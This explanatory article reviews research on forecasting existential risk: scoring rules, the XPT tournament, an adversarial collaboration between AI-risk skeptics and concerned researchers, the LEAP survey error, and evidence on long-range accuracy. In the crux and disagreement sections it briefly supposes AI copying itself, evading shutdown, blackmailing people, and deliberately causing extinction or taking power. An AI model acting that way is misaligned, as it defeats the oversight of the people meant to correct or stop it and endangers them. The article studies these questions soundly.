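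The experiment is better evidence for a related method, proxy scoring, which rewards people for coming close to a pooled forecast that stands in for the truth. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, found that proxy scoring could compete with ordinary scoring in a geopolitical tournament when there were few questions. Lehmann also describes a 2025 study by Atanasov and others on low-probability events, in which proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* reports that AI models' scores against one another's pooled forecasts correlate strongly with their scores against real outcomes. Researchers can check these results only on questions that resolve, where the pooled forecast is usually fairly good, so nobody knows whether a pooled forecast of extinction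 is a good substitute for the truth.

### When both teams make the same mistake

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that two groups can agree because they share a bias. Suppose two teams estimate the chance that a certain type of dam will fail within fifty years. Everyone has read the same handbook, which gives a base rate of 1% because it leaves out failures in countries that kept poor records. The true rate is 5%. Both teams have a median estimate of 1%, so everyone who says 1% gets a perfect score.

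Suppose one forecaster, Mei, finds the missing records. If she says 5%, reciprocal scoring penalizes her by (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. Under the Brier score, saying 5% would improve her expected score by the same amount. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives her an incentive to keep quiet about the most useful fact anyone has found.

Karger and colleagues recognize that forecasters may ignore private information or adjust their forecasts to fit other people's biases. They recommend choosing people who have forecast accurately in the past, because their forecasts should be less biased, and using large teams that share information freely. If each member of a fifty-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the missing records, the chance that nobody finds them is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so Mei could expect the other team to know about them too. Karger and colleagues would discourage laziness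 by having outside judges rate forecasters' explanations, and collusion by keeping the teams anonymous or using more than two.

These precautions are sensible but work less well for questions about catastrophe. Someone who forecasts elections well may still be biased about human extinction. In a team of twelve, the chance that nobody finds the records rises to 28%. Anyone who does find them must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. If everyone trusts the handbook, nobody may think to look for the records.

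A second study in *Reciprocal Scoring* shows that forecasters can agree and still be inaccurate. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 possible policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, while just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September.

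The teams might have misjudged the size of the pandemic but still ranked the policies correctly. Some later research agreed with their rankings, finding for instance that banning only large gatherings did little. But the teams rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that was never adopted, so the similarity of the teams' rankings mainly shows that the method gives repeatable answers.

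Afterwards, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. The distortion was small, but the researchers had recruited these participants for their success in earlier forecasting exercises, and others might behave differently.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call scores based on other people's forecasts a "silver standard". They would trust such scores only where they prove useful for reducing noise or bias, or for predicting events that can be checked. They also suggest "shadowing", in which forecasters give their own answer to every long-range question and also predict the other team's answer.

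The XPT later asked forecasters to predict one another's answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the 20% who did it worst. Perhaps the best predictors understood the arguments better, but people with typical views can also predict others well by assuming that others agree with them.

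### Other ways to pay

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward people for holding a minority view. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, and the method favors answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of forecasters say that the chance of extinction from AI exceeds 1%, but the group expected only 15% to say so. The serum would reward that 30%, whereas rewarding forecasters for matching the median would favor the majority. The reasoning is that people with inside knowledge often know that others lack it, so they expect to be outnumbered.

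The serum needs many respondents, a choice among fixed answers and, in theory, a shared starting point. Because it is hard to explain, researchers usually just tell participants that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann finds that this assurance makes people more truthful, whether or not they understand the serum. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings. Those asked only what they would give said 77% without the assurance and 47% with it. However, a more honest forecast of extinction may still be badly informed.

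Participants may also learn to exploit such schemes. In a test of a related method, they soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, while people paid a fixed fee were more truthful. Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of them for practical use.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose self-resolving prediction markets, which use the market's last forecast as the answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing, such as 2% if the organizer wants about fifty participants. When it closes, everyone except the last few forecasters earns money according to how much they moved the market toward the final forecast. The last few get a flat fee, because their forecasts could influence the final one too easily.

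This design removes much of Priya's reason to shade her forecast. The last forecaster will have seen her number and many later ones, so her best prediction of where the market will end is what she believes. Participants also can't profit by all repeating the same number, because nobody then improves on the previous forecast. The proof assumes that participants are rational, start from the same prior belief and have independent evidence. If that shared belief comes from a faulty handbook, the final forecast may contain the same error, with nobody left to correct it. Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing the design with real people to future work.

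Organizers can also pay forecasters on short-run indicators, events that will resolve soon and may bear on the long-range question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who do best. Mei would have a reason to share her records under this system, because dams would start to fail more often than the handbook implied. The system's weakness is the unproven link between the indicators and the catastrophe. Someone who predicts next year's AI test scores accurately may still be wrong about whether capable AI will kill anyone.

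### When a prediction of others looks like a belief

The same approach caused a mistake in the first results from LEAP, the expert survey, in November 2025. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the white paper that announced the results, said the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to rapid progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the predicted share of panelists as a probability.

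A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, so a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Yarrow Bouchard first noticed the error of treating one as the other in the LEAP survey, and the blogger titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In an example adapted from titotal's, a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP used, 36% is the best answer, even though the panelist's own probability is 23%.

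Nobody can correct the published figure by working backwards, because panelists may have answered different questions. The scenario description ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the white paper and its online announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel. He argued that the institute can score such an answer in 2030, even though people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the white paper's five main findings, which each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the other results, but noted that only a few of the 18 questions, including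 this one, were about AI progress as a whole.

titotal also pointed out that people with very different beliefs can give the same answer. One panelist might say 50% because rapid progress seems as likely as not, and another because the panel seems likely to vote at random. titotal therefore recommended asking panelists for their own probability of rapid progress, which nobody can score objectively, alongside a prediction about the panel, which the institute can.

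## What happened when superforecasters and experts debated extinction?

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts estimated how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100, and were paid to persuade one another. *The Extinction Tournament* (Alexander, 2023) describes the hope that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would settle on good estimates. After four months of discussion, the two groups' estimates were still far apart.

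The results reflect what participants thought in 2022. They made the last changes to their forecasts by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and years before most of today's AI systems came out.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, though some accounts swap the two numbers. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who studied existential risk in general. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

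The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next they joined mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another mixed team's summary of its reasoning and could revise their forecasts again.

Besides the questions about 2100, participants answered dozens with nearer deadlines. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, these questions will let researchers check in the coming decades whether people who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030 and 2050. For the distant questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring in a test of bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other people's forecasts well.

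### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives each group's median forecast. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The expert figures in the AI row come from the AI experts.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

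Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction was 0.074%, compared with 0.55% among experts on the subject. Superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe but a 0.01% chance of causing extinction.

The groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but AI stands out much less in relative terms. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general difference in how likely people think disasters are, which arguments about AI would not resolve.

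The superforecasters also ranked the risks in an unusual order, considering nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Toby Ord had estimated the existential risk from engineered pathogens at about thirty times that from nuclear war. His definition of existential risk covers more than extinction, but that alone can hardly explain such a large reversal.

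The institute also published confidence intervals for the medians, and these look surprisingly narrow. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% interval was only about twice the bottom. The interval shows how precisely the tournament measured the typical superforecaster's opinion, not how far that opinion might be from the truth.

### Why did so few people change their minds?

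One possibility is that participants did not engage with each other enough. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote Damien Laird, a participant who saw comments and chat messages dwindle as the tournament went on. Others described similar problems in comments on the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question. This participant had about a dozen teammates, most with anonymous usernames, and their feedback often took more than a week. By then, the participant had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements properly, and doubted that comment threads were enough.

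These accounts explain why many people stopped arguing, but they explain less well why few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The choice of experts may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% against 19%. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more willing to believe in extinction this century, but nobody tested this. Such selection could explain why the experts' estimates started out so high, and their median may not represent their professions, but selection doesn't by itself explain why months of discussion failed to bring the groups together.

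Some participants thought the others knew too little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk seriously, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted being unprepared to defend the view that AI was "underhyped", after spending so much time among people who already agreed. Another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with serious criticism of their views. Both complaints could be right, and if no one on a team clearly knew more than the others, its members had little reason to defer to each other.

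Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought than if they were weighing the evidence as probability theory recommends. They suggest participants may have done this more freely on questions where no result would soon embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These believers also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

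The institute could compare that overestimate with what others had said, so it is an error. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of error. Someone who expects the danger to come from AI systems far more capable than those of 2022 should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The most and least worried participants agreed about most of 45 shorter-range indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither side has reason to defer to the other based on near-term accuracy.

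### A second attempt with fewer people

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again under better conditions with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The results appeared in March 2024. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, and all eleven had said in the XPT that AI had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants.

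All 22 forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does, as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Participants had to put in far more work than in the XPT's comment threads. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Skeptics read essays arguing for concern about AI and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement.

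| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Lowest and highest at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small change owed little to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out in March, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think AI might take power without destroying humanity, and one gave no reason.

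Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The skeptics' highest estimate, 2%, was close to the concerned participants' lowest, 2.4%. But the skeptics' highest estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, a far larger ratio than the one between the two groups' medians.

A survey at the end asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, and most could describe their opponents' case in the opponents' own terms. The concerned group knew that skeptics doubted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The skeptics knew that the concerned group expected rapid progress and feared that companies would cut corners. However, one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity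 to survive.

In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call the project "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, but in their conclusion they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems right. The project shows that people can spend weeks on the other side's arguments, understand most of them and still not be persuaded. But the institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and people with less settled views might have shifted more.

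### Events that would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising questions and about an hour each on four. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would think the risk of an existential catastrophe was if it happened.

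To compare questions, the team calculated how much a person could expect to learn from each answer. In their example, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and otherwise she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new forecasts average 20%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent.

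The logarithmic score shows what the answer is worth to her. Her expected penalty today is

−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.500.

The same formula gives a penalty of 0.593 for a forecast of 28% and 0.435 for a forecast of 15.7%, which average 0.490 when weighted by the probability of each forecast. If she knew whether the catastrophe will happen, her penalty would fall to zero. Knowing about the self-copying AI lowers it by only 0.010 on average, about 2% as much. The question about self-copying AI would still have been one of the better ones for the concerned group.

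The next table shows some of the cruxes, with each group's median chance of the event by 2030 and its median forecast of existential catastrophe if it does happen. Without assuming any of these events, the median forecast of existential catastrophe was 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens |
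|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
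| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The typical participant found economic growth, a favorite subject in public debates about AI, uninformative about the risk. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds, probably because participants expected a trusted colleague to have good evidence for changing position. Skeptics had no such confidence in alignment researchers, and the median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if those researchers became less worried.

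The best question for reducing disagreement was whether an organization such as METR would find dangerous abilities when testing AI models. The typical pair on this question was a skeptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake's forecast was 0.2% and Yael's was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers find the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake and Yael's combined estimate of the chance that testers find the abilities is about 22%, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point, or roughly 5%.

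The expected agreement comes from the scenario in which AI systems still lack these abilities in 2030 and concerned participants become a little less worried. If the abilities appear, both sides may become more worried but end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose both accept that some discovery multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five. A person at 25% should move to about 63%, while a person at 0.1% should move to only 0.5%. The gap would grow from 25 points to 62, even though both drew the same lesson from the same evidence.

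A very low forecast also limits how much its holder can expect to change it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1% or higher, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. The small changes that skeptics expected therefore follow partly from their low forecasts, and do not prove that they were stubborn.

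There are good reasons to treat the 5% figure as rough. The researchers did not ask what participants would think if several of these events happened together, and a few surprises in the same direction might matter much more than any one alone. Participants' answers were also unstable. One question concerned a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any such deaths. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

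Concerned participants also misjudged what would change their forecasts. They often expected new AI policies to have little effect, but when they did change their forecasts, the main reason they gave was political attention to AI. In a conditional forecast, people predict what they would believe if something happened, and nobody knows how well those predictions match what they later believe.

### Agreement over a thousand years

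The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. The outcomes included AI causing extinction, halving the human population, and leaving people so badly off that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median implied a 40% chance of at least one of these, and the skeptics' implied 30%.

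| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up to 100%. The first row shows that much of the agreement came from including milder outcomes. Even for the period before 2100, the concerned group's estimate was less than five times the skeptics', compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe. Extending the period closed most of the remaining gap, but the groups still expected bad outcomes at very different times, so they would give quite different advice to a government deciding what to do about AI now.

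Both groups also expected powerful AI. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant predicted that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median skeptic predicted 2450, and three skeptics said it would never happen.

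Skeptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought that important tasks would remain beyond AI even after it had mastered most others, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a joint decision to hold back, while the concerned group put the chance at 4%. The concerned group thought AI would speed up its own development and could act in the world by paying or blackmailing people instead of waiting for robots.

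The sharpest disagreement was over AI acting on its own. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being this century. They found it fairly easy to imagine people doing great harm with AI, but much harder to imagine AI choosing to kill everyone.

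Participants who agreed that an event mattered could still disagree about what it would mean. The researchers asked about "transformative" growth, in which the world economy expands by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a median chance of 43% and the skeptics 2%, and their ranges did not overlap. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others that AI had become capable enough to be dangerous.

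### What each side thought the other had wrong

Skeptics accused the concerned group of trusting stories too much. Blake thought the group spent too long among people who shared their views, imagining disasters that would probably have little to do with reality. He compared their fears to those about the Y2K computer bug. Skeptics also questioned why an AI system would bother to kill everyone. Blake said that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

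Concerned participants replied that an AI system could cause extinction without hating people. It might see them as a threat to its plans, or use up the land and energy they need to live. Humans drove many large mammals to extinction after arriving on new continents, and the concerned group thought this was a better guide than humanity's own long survival to what might happen when people meet a more intelligent species. They thought skeptics relied too heavily on base rates from a world without advanced AI.

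Teshi, another concerned participant, traced much of the dispute to how each side set up the problem. Skeptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with an independent 50% chance, the risk of extinction is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The concerned group listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of those, with the same independent 50% chances, humanity has about a 3% chance of surviving, and the risk is about 97%. Someone who knows almost nothing about the individual steps can reach either answer by choosing which list to write. Neither calculation is reliable, because the steps in both lists are unlikely to be independent.

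This makes the skeptics' distrust of long arguments harder to assess. A commenter on the institute's summary defended that distrust, saying that long arguments about the future have usually been wrong, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception. The commenter also suspected that people who work on AI safety have more reason to fool themselves, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history.

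Another commenter saw a more innocent reason for the concerned group's reliance on long arguments, which is that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point out that it never has. How much weight to give the skeptics' refusal to change their minds still depends on whether their forecasting skill carries over to AI, which nobody has yet shown.

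Several of the skeptics considered their own estimates of AI risk worryingly high, and one said a 1% risk was "a high risk". Another argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. On that view, much of the numerical disagreement would make no difference to policy. Both sides described their long-range numbers as rough guesses.

Nearly all the project's short-run questions will resolve by the end of 2030. The answers will show which group better predicted AI development up to then, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should count in favor of that group's forecast for 2100.

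## How well have forecasts held up over long periods and on AI progress?

Few forecasts from past decades are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy notes that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to judge, while others concerned quantities that nobody measures reliably any more. Tetlock's early research is a small exception. In 1988 and 1997 he collected forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 all of them could be scored.

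### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Participants estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether national borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly. Someone might be able to judge which countries are likely to build a bomb within 25 years, even though nobody can expect to name the US president that far ahead.

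| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year of distance | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear weapons did much better than the other participants. They were only slightly better calibrated, but their discrimination was twice as high, at 0.046 against 0.023. They also scored better than a forecaster who always stated the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that this advantage did not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts.

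*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough that a well-informed newspaper reader could miss something important. AI is technical too, which might favor experts. But experts on AI catastrophe have no earlier cases to study, unlike proliferation experts, who had several countries that had already built bombs.

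The study is also small. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and most spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. The nuclear results cover 126 combinations of country and period. The answer was yes for ten of these, all because of tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The experts' advantage therefore rests on three events, two of them closely linked, since Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. Tetlock and his coauthors also found that this advantage would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

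The last row of the table shows that forecasts got worse over longer periods. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the average Brier score rose by about 0.04 for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders. Some of that rise was unavoidable, because more countries change over a longer period, which makes outcomes less certain. Always forecasting the true base rate for nuclear weapons would have scored 0.02 at 5 years and 0.10 at 25 years, a larger rise than the forecasters'. So a worse score at 25 years does not by itself mean that forecasters had lost their ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

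Long-range forecasts also depend on whether people combine yearly risks correctly. A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year comes to about 63% over a century, but someone who mistakenly adds the yearly chances would get 100%, and someone who averages them would get 1%. Tetlock and his coauthors cite earlier research showing that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, so forecasts for 2100 could be too low even if people judge the yearly risk well.

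None of this measures skill at very small probabilities. The researchers left out subjects where fewer than 5% of cases changed in 25 years. Their answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who believed the probability was 2% had to answer zero, and 65% of answers were zero. The study is good evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but it provides little evidence on whether anyone can distinguish a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance.

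### A million forecasts over shorter periods

There is far more evidence about forecasts that resolve within hours, months or a few years. *The knowability of the future*, a 2026 PNAS study by Dickerson, Gilead and three colleagues, covers about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) wrote in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that this result can't be beaten.

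Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, was less impressed, because well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Decker therefore used Brier scores to compare the markets with alternative forecasts. The markets consistently beat the alternatives Decker tried, except for sports betting odds. On geopolitical questions, they beat an Uppsala University model that forecasts combat deaths. The markets therefore contain useful information, though Decker cautions that without prediction markets, people might not have relied on these alternatives.

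According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026), the study's forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, before much of the relevant information had appeared. Accuracy then kept improving, mostly because participants got better at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Early forecasts can thus be well calibrated but less able to separate the two. However, the first quarter of a two-month contract ends after about two weeks, so this is not evidence about forecasts made decades ahead.

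The forecasts were good on average, but they also had errors in the subjects that matter most to governments. Probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that calibration depends on how long a contract has left to run as well as on its subject. Le used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate the power to which a price's odds must be raised to match how often events happened. A power of 1 means prices are well calibrated, and a higher power means they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average power was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. At 1.32, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a chance of about 14%. Political prices were less well calibrated. A week before closing, a price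 of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83%. Le estimates that around half the variation between categories could be noise, but political prices were too close to 50% on both sites.

Prices that are too close to 50% make unlikely events look likelier than they are, which may partly explain the high forecasts for conflict. It would be a mistake to apply the same correction to a 1% chance of catastrophe, because Le's analysis excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, and its longest category was "more than a month".

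### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities that participants gave in 2022 to four AI outcomes that later occurred. Three were scores on the standard AI tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

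| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on every outcome. But both groups expected too much from climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

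So the forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall despite the large gap on AI. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

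Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favored both rules. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Buyers of such forecasts should therefore ask how they compare with a simple extrapolation of past data.

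### Near-term accuracy and views about 2100

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the common arguments that unworried participants fail to see what is happening around them and that worried participants are bad forecasters.

The two sides gave very different probabilities for 2100, so at most one can be right, but their near-term accuracy does not show which is closer. The result also leaves open whether forecasting skill matters over the long term, because the accuracy score combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices. Someone who foresaw the progress in AI but misjudged hydrogen could look average.

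A score based on 38 questions also reflects a lot of luck, which pulls correlations toward zero. Suppose the true correlation between skill and some view about 2100 is 0.3, but skill explains only a tenth of the differences in scores. The measured correlation would then be about 0.09, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 169 people.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

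### AI forecasts since 2025

Forecasters have had time to learn from these surprises, but newer forecasts have often been too low as well. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, with what had happened. Todd concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

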